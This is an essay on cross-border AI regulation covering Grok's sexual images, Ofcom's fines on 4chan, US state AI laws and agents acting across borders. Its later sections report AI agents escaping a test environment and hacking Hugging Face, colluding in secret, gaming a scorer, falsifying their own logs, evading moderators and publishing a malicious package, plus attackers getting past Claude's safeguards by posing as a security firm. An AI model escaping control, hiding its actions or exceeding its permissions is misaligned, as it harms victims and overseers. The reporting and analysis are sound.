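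Network blocking requires internet providers to cut off a service. They can remove its name from the directory that turns web addresses into numerical ones, but users can switch to another directory. Internet providers can instead block the numerical address, but this may also block thousands of unrelated websites that share it. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another country, gets around both methods. Even when a chatbot's website is blocked, people can still use the same model in other companies' products or, as with DeepSeek in Italy, download it.

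Brazil's block had these weaknesses. X briefly became available again in September 2024 when it moved its traffic to servers that many other websites also used. Moraes had threatened people who used VPNs to reach X with fines of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. Even so, X appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Brazil restored access on 8 October, less than six weeks after the block began. Determined people could still reach X during the block, but enough users and advertisers had left to make it costly for the company.

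### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a firm earns P in a country and would have to spend K to comply with its law. If the firm refuses, blocking removes a share b of its earnings, and the government has a probability q of collecting a fine F. Complying leaves the firm with P − K. Defiance leaves it, on average, with P − bP − qF. Compliance therefore beats defiance when:

K < bP + qF

In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $50 million, compliance costs $10 million, and the fine is $20 million with a 5 per cent chance of collection.

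| Share of earnings lost to blocking | Expected cost of defiance | Cost of compliance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 | Defy |
| 50 per cent | 25 + 1 = 26 | 10 | Comply |

The firm complies once blocking would remove 18 per cent of its earnings in the country. The fine has little influence because the government will probably never collect it. If blocking removed only 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 100, twice the firm's earnings in the country, to make compliance cheaper. Raising the chance of collection above 25 per cent would also make compliance cheaper, with no increase in the fine.

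A firm can also leave the country. If it earned only 5 there and compliance still cost 10, it would never comply. It would stay without complying if the block were weak, but leave if the block removed 90 per cent of its earnings, assuming that leaving also ended the risk of a fine. Strong pressure on small services may therefore protect people by removing the service rather than making it safer.

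Real firms also consider things the model omits. Giving in to one government may encourage others to make demands, which makes complying less attractive. Defiance may attract customers or political support. The government also has to be willing to use its powers, which is less likely if the firm's home country threatens to retaliate.

### Grok's sexual images

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it remove the clothes from real people in photographs. Some of the pictures showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, made by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

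Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed on 11 January. On 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation into X that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The Philippines also blocked Grok that week. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and in February French police searched X's Paris office.

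X had limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January, before any of the blocks. On 14 January it announced that Grok would also no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The three Asian countries had restored access by 1 February, after receiving promises of better safeguards.

The model helps explain why the company gave way. Refusing a category of requests is much cheaper than retraining a model, so K was probably small. The blocks threatened most of Grok's earnings in three countries, and other countries might have copied them. But so many governments acted at once, including California's, that nobody can say how much the blocks contributed. X might have changed Grok because of the publicity alone.

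The change was also incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. A company can promise enough to end a block and then spend less on safeguards once the pressure has gone, so compliance isn't always the single decision it is in the model. A government could respond by testing the service itself before restoring access and at intervals afterwards.

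Formal investigations have been much slower than the blocks. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the European Commission opened its case, Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome. She argues that X should have dealt with the danger earlier, because the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

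Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed its new ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The ban has the advantage of applying to the AI system itself, so regulators don't have to show that a platform managed its risks badly. But an operator with no European assets could ignore it as easily as any other rule.

X has much more to lose in Europe than such an operator, because it has offices and advertisers there and uses the courts. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies went to court to challenge Ofcom's requests for information about content moderation, and lost. They objected to the burden of the requests, which a company normally does when it expects to have to answer.

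### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan, an American discussion site with anonymous users, isn't an AI company, but its dispute with Ofcom is relevant because, like many small AI services, it has no staff, servers or other presence in the UK. According to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom applied British law anyway because 4chan had told advertisers that more than 7 per cent of its 20 million monthly visitors were British. That would be at least 1.4 million people.

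| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | Ofcom asks 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content |
| 10 June 2025 | Ofcom opens an investigation after receiving no answer |
| August 2025 | 4chan and another American site, Kiwi Farms, sue Ofcom in Washington |
| 13 October 2025 | Ofcom fines 4chan £20,000 for not providing information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | Ofcom imposes further fines of £520,000, mostly for having no age checks |
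| 15 September 2026 | An American judge dismisses the sites' lawsuit |
| 20 October 2026 | Ofcom's chief executive tells Parliament that it may never recover some fines |

The daily penalties from the first decision reached £6,000 (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) sets out more daily penalties from April 2026, which could add about £48,000 over 60 days and bring the total to roughly £594,000. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

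If the chance of 4chan paying were equal to the share of Ofcom's fines, by value, that gets paid, the expected cost of the £594,000 it was fined would be about £11,000. Age checks would probably cost more than that, and they might drive away people who came to the site to be anonymous. Ofcom had not gotten 4chan blocked by 20 October, so b was zero. On these assumptions, the model predicts that 4chan would defy Ofcom, even though the fines look large for a small company.

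4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, doesn't expect a block to make the site comply. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), he writes that his client has "already priced that in" and that people could use VPNs. He has an obvious interest in making Ofcom look powerless, but a site with few British advertisers might lose little money even if it lost most of its British visitors.

Other companies have reacted differently. According to a report on the evidence to Parliament, relayed in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. The report counts nine unpaid fines out of eleven, but Griffiths' letter shows that eleven is the number of companies, not fines.

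Unpaid fines are also a poor measure of whether the law changes behaviour. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of Britain's top 100 pornography sites have age checks. Even Byrne counts only four refusals, all by his clients, among about 200 American platforms that Ofcom had contacted. The others may not all comply fully, but open defiance seems rare among businesses that want British customers.

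### Why foreign courts don't collect fines

4chan and another site asked an American court to stop Ofcom before it tried to collect anything. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that Ofcom, as part of the British state, was immune from the lawsuit. The sites argued that an exception for commercial activity applied, but he considered Ofcom's conduct regulatory. He said they were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

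He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. 4chan could raise that defence if Ofcom asked an American court to enforce a fine. In 2006, an American appeals court similarly dismissed Yahoo's case over the French order on Nazi merchandise, and its judges reached no majority on whether the order was enforceable.

Ofcom would probably lose if it tried to collect in American courts. The judge noted that these courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment. Congress strengthened this protection in 2010 with the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

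A fine is also hard to collect abroad for a reason unrelated to speech. Under an old common-law rule, courts don't enforce another country's penal laws. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in an American case in 1825, and English courts apply the same principle. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offence against the public from laws that compensate an injured person. An Ofcom fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it is penal under that distinction. An American regulator trying to collect a fine in London would face the same difficulty.

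Damages are easier to enforce abroad than fines. If the applicant in Spain won damages from an American company, she could ask a court in the company's home state to recognise the judgment, as long as the Spanish court had proper jurisdiction and the award didn't offend American public policy. Legislators who expect most AI providers to be abroad therefore have a reason to let victims sue for damages as well as letting regulators impose fines. But individuals would have to pay for two sets of proceedings, and many harms are too small or too hard to trace to make that worthwhile.

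### Trade threats, visa bans and shield laws

Besides not enforcing foreign fines in its courts, the American government has threatened trade retaliation over them. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that affected American technology companies. After the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

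A week later, on 23 December, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of these leaders was Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the estimate of Grok's images a month later.

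Brazil has faced stronger retaliation. In July 2025 the United States imposed financial sanctions on Moraes and raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, citing Brazil's treatment of American platforms and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers used for such tariffs did not authorise them, but the government can still impose tariffs under other trade laws, including one aimed at unfair foreign practices.

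The compliance model leaves out the cost to the EU of enforcing its rules, and these threats raise that cost. X would still lose as much if it lost its European users. But if a fine of €120 million puts billions of euros of exports at risk, a regulator may delay or choose a smaller penalty. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. Outsiders can't tell whether that pressure has delayed the Grok investigation, because complicated DSA cases were already slow before the pressure began.

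Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would create a different kind of deterrent. Byrne, who is campaigning for the GRANITE Act, says in extracts quoted in Tsai's post that either bill would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over their orders. The GRANITE Act would give companies like 4chan the "sword" that Contreras refused them, but other countries could respond by letting their own companies sue American agencies. The United States would be exposed to such suits because its export controls restrict what foreign businesses can do with chips outside America.

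The argument for resistance is strongest against rules that would change what Americans can read or write. If a site deleted lawful American posts worldwide to satisfy a British regulator, Britain would gain influence over American speech. Ofcom replies that the Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. 4chan could therefore comply by treating British visitors differently, but it would still have to spend money, collect information and answer to a government whose authority it rejects.

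A home government has a weaker argument against foreign enforcement when it forbids the same conduct. Creating sexual images of children is a crime in the United States too, and California opened its own investigation into Grok. A foreign regulator that demands safeguards in that case is mostly asking for what American authorities also want. Rules on hiring discrimination or training data are more likely to provoke a dispute, because the EU and the US federal government disagree about what companies should have to do.

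Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, sees a broader contest in which governments use AI rules to promote national interests and companies try to influence those rules. If firms can choose the weakest rules, regulation differs too little between countries in practice and governments lose control. If every country insists on its own rules, firms face conflicting demands. He expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs, although high stakes may push others towards isolation.

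### The same dispute inside the United States

The US federal government objects to American states' AI rules for some of the same reasons it objects to European ones. California can regulate a Texas company that offers a model to Californians, but a state that tries to regulate activity outside its borders may violate the US Constitution.

The main limit is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states can't interfere with that commerce too much even when Congress has passed no law. The doctrine has three parts, which the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina explains in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*:

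- States can't discriminate against businesses from other states. New Jersey, for example, could not close its landfills to rubbish from elsewhere.
- States can't directly control what happens in other states, although the scope of this rule is now uncertain.
- States can't place a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. This is called Pike balancing, after a 1970 case.

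Iowa's ban on 65-foot lorries, which neighbouring states allowed, failed the balancing test. Drivers had to go around Iowa or move their loads to smaller vehicles, and the Supreme Court did not believe that the ban made roads safer.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm that published the discussion, invests in AI companies and has helped fund a campaign group that wants a single federal framework. It argues that Congress should govern the national market for AI models while states police harmful uses within their borders. The lawyers on its panel are more cautious and acknowledge several points in the states' favour.

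The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farms were. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers there had to change their barns or lose Californian customers. The Supreme Court upheld the law. All nine justices agreed that its practical effects outside California were not enough to strike it down, but they disagreed about Pike balancing, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits.

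California's pork law worked like a deployment hook, because Iowa farmers broke it only if their meat was sold in California, even though complying required work in Iowa. Mezzina contrasts this with a law that would make it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely if the meat later reached California. Such a law would regulate the farm itself, and he thinks it would still raise serious constitutional questions.

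By the same reasoning, a state has a strong legal basis for requiring a developer to publish safety information before offering a model to the state's residents, but a weaker one for telling a developer in another state how to train a model that those residents may never use. California's SB 53, unlike New York's RAISE Act, has no express geographical limit, but another panellist, Allon Kedem, notes that state courts can read a general law as covering only activity connected to the state, which would avoid much of the problem.

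Challengers have two stronger arguments. William Jay, the third lawyer on the panel, objects to rules that bar a company from marketing a model until it files documents with a state. If the ban applied everywhere, a developer would need New York's permission to launch in Ohio or France. Even if the paperwork cost little, the state would be controlling sales outside its borders.

The other argument is that the burdens of different states' rules add up. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California, but a developer can't cheaply train 50 versions of a frontier model. If states imposed conflicting training rules, the strictest could determine how the model worked for everyone. Four justices in the pork case thought businesses could avoid an unlawful burden by changing their methods or not selling in California. Five disagreed, but Mezzina points out that lower courts might still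 have to treat the four justices' reasoning as controlling because of how the votes were divided.

States can answer that most current laws don't conflict. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow safety plans, and one good plan could satisfy both. The cost is small for companies that spend billions on training. The laws also have a local benefit if a model trained in Texas can help someone attack a California hospital. A challenger would have to show actual conflicts or heavy costs, not just the possibility that 50 states might one day disagree.

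President Trump took the challengers' side in an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over AI laws, including for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He asked for a federal law to override state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

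Companies have also challenged these laws in court. xAI sued California in December 2025 over the training-data disclosures that AB 2013 requires. It argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

In April xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, arguing among other things that the law reached beyond the state's borders. The Justice Department joined the case but relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not the Commerce Clause. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The federal government and xAI got much of what they wanted without a ruling on how far a state can regulate AI developed elsewhere.

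Congress could settle the dispute over California's and New York's authority through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December. Many opponents did not want to cancel state protections without a federal replacement. Preemption also would not bind foreign governments, so a developer freed from SB 53 would still have to meet its obligations under the EU AI Act.

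## Autonomous agents that act across borders

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction, so it may take a harmful step that nobody requested. When an agent breaks into a computer, investigators may have to find out who was running it before they can decide whose law applies. By contrast, Ofcom knew who ran 4chan, and the Italian regulator knew who ran ChatGPT.

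Suppose a shop owner in Brazil asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent uses the American company's model, which runs in Norway, and the software that carries out the agent's actions runs on a rented server in the Netherlands. The agent looks for suppliers through a Canadian search service. One supplier, in Portugal, shows its prices only to registered customers. The agent finds a password left on a public web page, logs in and copies the supplier's customer database along with the prices. The supplier can see only that somebody connected from a Dutch address.

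Portugal has a strong territorial claim because the break-in took effect on a computer there, much as the collision in the Lotus case took effect aboard a Turkish ship. It is harder to say who committed an offence. Hacking laws usually require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and the shop owner did not know that the agent would do so. A rule that required intended effects, like the one in the Alcoa case, would not cover the American company for the same reason.

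### Tracing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are American, so there was little doubt about which country could act. Even so, it took nine days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to discover where the agents came from.

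Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face could tell from the log what the agents had done, but not who was running them or which model they used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

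| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, but staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unknown AI agents have attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
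| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The connection came from stolen credentials. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another online service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had kept their files somewhere else, or if OpenAI had not looked, Hugging Face might have had little evidence to work with.

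The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, counts four other platforms, but OpenAI's later report describes only these two in detail. Each service put another company between the victim and the source, and in an international case those companies might each have been in a different country.

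### What the outside investigation found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

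Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the check the agents were trying to defeat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

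Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. OpenAI describes one that paused for this reason until another agent told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's staff had set up the test and chosen its safeguards, but the instruction to attack came from other software. A court would therefore find it easier to ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care than to look for a person who ordered the break-in.

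The evidence was not fully reliable. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, although it thought those agents were often unreliable.

The investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Three researchers spent six days at the company, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. That concern is sensible when access depends on an invitation, and it is a good reason for governments to have investigators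 who don't need one.

### Incidents that nobody reported

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, beginning in April. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they were not. Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

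One of the three was a security company that Claude had not targeted. Claude had published a malicious package in a public software library, which it treated as part of a simulation, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to the company. Even someone who had read Claude's records beforehand could not have told which company or country the attack would reach.

A case in Germany came to light only because outside researchers went looking for one. In late August, they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German website for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents had been using the site since May to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

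The researchers identified OpenAI from circumstantial evidence. About half of the agents chose names suggesting a link to the company, server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. Anyone can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server, so the staff visits were probably the best clue. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after Reuters published the story. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said company officials had known about it for weeks.

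Volunteers then searched for similar messages elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it lacked independent confirmation and they couldn't link most of the sites to any company. Reuters lists two Polish tech workers' personal sites among those affected, and the University of Toronto was looking into the matter. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents reusing exposed access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI service. Poland and Canada could have claimed authority over what happened on sites there, but a hobbyist who finds strange text on an old web page is unlikely to report it to the police.

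The authorities knew the company's name but still didn't have all the facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of obstructing his investigation. The complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

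Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, and wants the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it is cooperating. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by agents (Claims Journal, 2026, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*). Portugal can't expect a quick answer to a letter asking OpenAI for records if California needs a lawsuit to get them from a company in San Francisco.

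### When a person directs the agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes an operation the company detected in September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting a target to attacking it. Claude also invented some results, so the attackers had to check them.

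The legal position is simpler here than in the Hugging Face case, because people chose the victims and intended the harm. A prosecutor in any victim's country could charge the attackers under ordinary hacking laws. But China is unlikely to hand over people who were working for it, so Anthropic was the only party that could be made to act. It closed the accounts, warned the organisations and gave information to the authorities, which it could do because the attackers depended on a model running on servers it controlled. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic published no technical evidence that would let others check the attribution, so the public case against China depends largely on the company's word.

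### The same break-in with three different operators

The Portuguese supplier's records might look the same whether the American company was testing the agent, the Brazilian shop owner was using it, or a stranger was running it at home on an open-weight model. The Portuguese authorities would have very different options in each case.

| | Agent under test on the developer's servers | Brazilian customer's agent, using the developer's API | Agent on a self-hosted open-weight model |
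|---|---|---|---|
| Output hook | Portugal can claim authority over the developer | Portugal can claim authority over the customer and perhaps the developer | Portugal can claim authority over an operator it may never identify |
| Deployment hook | Weak, because nobody has been offered the model | Brazil can regulate the sale and use; the EU can regulate the developer if it also sells the model there | The EU can regulate whoever released the weights, but they can't recall the copies |
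| Compute hook | Norway or the United States can order a shutdown | Norway can reach the model and the Netherlands can reach the rented server | Useful only if the operator rents the hardware |
| Who can be found | The developer, if it checks its records or the victim finds a clue | The developer, then the customer through account and payment records | Perhaps only the owner of the last server the agent used |
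| Who can be compelled | The developer | The developer; the customer only with Brazil's help | A hosting company, or the operator if police find them in a country that cooperates |

Portugal's hacking and data protection laws are a safer basis for its claim than the output clause of the EU AI Act. The agent's commands are a kind of output, but it's unclear whether anyone "used" them in the EU. Bartylla's test for systems that control a physical environment suggests that someone did, if a computer network counts as an environment. The foreseeability test in the European Commission's transparency guidelines suggests the opposite, because nobody foresaw or authorised the break-in. That test could excuse an agent's developer because the agent did something unexpected. An effects clause like South Korea's avoids this problem, as long as the harm reaches the domestic market or a user.

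The quickest way to stop the customer's agent is to cut off its access to the model. Dutch police could seize the rented server, but the customer, or the agent itself, could rent another within minutes. The American company can block the account everywhere at once. It also knows more than the police, because its records may contain both the shop owner's request for prices and the agent's decision to use the password. These records could clear the shop owner, so honest customers have reason to want them kept.

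Nobody holds such records for the self-hosted agent unless its operator does. Police would have to follow network addresses from one server to the next, as they do with human hackers, and each server might require a request to another government. Running one agent takes far too little computation to reach a compute threshold. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, so such cases may become common.

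### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier shows a website which agent is visiting and who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching one to each running copy of a system, with information such as the system's developer and any past incidents. A name alone would prove little, as the agents on the German wiki showed, so practical schemes use cryptographic signatures. The operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one.

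OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests in this way since 2025. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, formed a working group on the method. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents that covers identity. These efforts are voluntary. A Portuguese website can check an American agent's signature without a treaty, but the authorities would need help from whoever issued the identifier to learn who holds it. Countries would also have to agree on which issuers to trust.

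Identifiers would have done little to stop the summer's incidents directly. An agent that breaks out of a test can leave its requests unsigned, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. A website could refuse unsigned requests, but it would also block ordinary people, whose browsers don't sign theirs. To tell people from agents, it might have to make visitors prove they are human, which would threaten anonymous reading and speech. Identifiers are more useful for agents like the shop owner's, whose operators don't want to hide.

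### Action logs

Logs can help after an incident even if the agent had no identifier. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require most high-risk systems to record events automatically, and will require deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that compares prices wouldn't normally be high-risk. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that a log also needs to be protected from the agent it describes, for example by having a separate system write it.

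Logs held abroad are useful only if investigators can get them in time. Traditional requests between governments often take months. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors order many online service providers to hand over data directly, usually within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover foreign companies that offer those services in the EU, but apply only in criminal proceedings. A hobbyist in a country without such an arrangement would still have to persuade the police to make a formal request.

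The main objection is privacy. A log of everything a personal agent does could include its user's emails, medical appointments and bank balance, and a government that could demand the log would learn far more than it needed for most investigations. One compromise is to encrypt the full log and release only the part about a particular incident. Reading logs is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits in its investigation. A large developer can afford that, but the Portuguese supplier probably can't.

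### Registering operators

Governments could require anyone who runs a capable agent to register a name and address, as many do for owners of larger drones. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends linking each agent to a responsible person or department. Companies that sell access to models could do much of the work of checking identities. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before giving them access to certain models.

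Registration works across borders only if other countries run honest registers and share the entries. Otherwise an operator can register a shell company in a country that makes few checks, as Huawei reportedly did to order chips from TSMC. Compulsory registration would also burden students and small businesses that use agents for harmless work, while spies and criminals would ignore it. A narrower rule could cover only agents with strong hacking abilities or control over other people's money.

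### Who should pay for the damage

Liability doesn't require the authorities to identify a harmful agent in advance. If a company tests an agent on its own servers, it is both the developer and the deployer, so there is only one obvious defendant. Liability is harder to assign in the shop owner's case, because the shop owner chose the task and the agent's permissions but couldn't inspect the model, while the American company shaped the model's behaviour but never saw the supplier's website.

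Courts have already held deployers responsible for simpler systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including who caused the harm.

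The EU has moved towards making developers liable for defects. Its new product liability law covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and they can claim against the importer or authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. In that respect the law is stronger than the GDPR. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury and damage to personal property, so neither Hugging Face nor the Portuguese supplier could use it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

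Liability also gives companies too little reason for care if victims rarely find them. Suppose a break-in would cause $10 million of damage and the victim has a one-in-five chance of tracing it to the developer. The developer's expected liability is:

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

The developer would save money by not spending $3 million on a precaution certain to prevent the break-in. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists Polinsky and Shavell propose dividing the damage by the chance of being held liable. Here that gives an award of $50 million and restores the expected cost to $10 million. But other countries may not enforce such awards. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. Better logs would help more in international cases, because they make the developer easier to trace and so reduce the need for a multiplied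 award.

### Duties on the services that agents use

Agents need accounts, servers, email addresses and payments, and the companies that supply them are often easier to find than the agent's operator. These companies can also act before anyone knows who is responsible. For example, the public library where Claude published its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour. A law could require large services to cancel exposed passwords, limit suspicious automated activity and preserve evidence for investigators. The agents in the Hugging Face case relied heavily on exposed credentials, so cancelling them quickly might have slowed the attack.

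A country can impose these duties on services within its borders without asking another government for help. To reach foreign services, it again has to regulate them by where they are offered. The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, already requires many cloud companies, data centres and online marketplaces to manage security risks and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Certain foreign providers that offer these services in the EU must appoint a representative there.

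Services may respond to such duties by shutting out every agent. Major American banks have been blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. That protects customers from agents that misbehave, but it also stops them from choosing useful ones and can favour the bank's own product. Small sites may be unable to meet such duties. The volunteers who run a 25-year-old wiki can't monitor traffic around the clock, and NIS2 exempts most small organisations for similar reasons. An agent looking for somewhere to leave messages can choose a small site.

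## Risks that arise before a model is released

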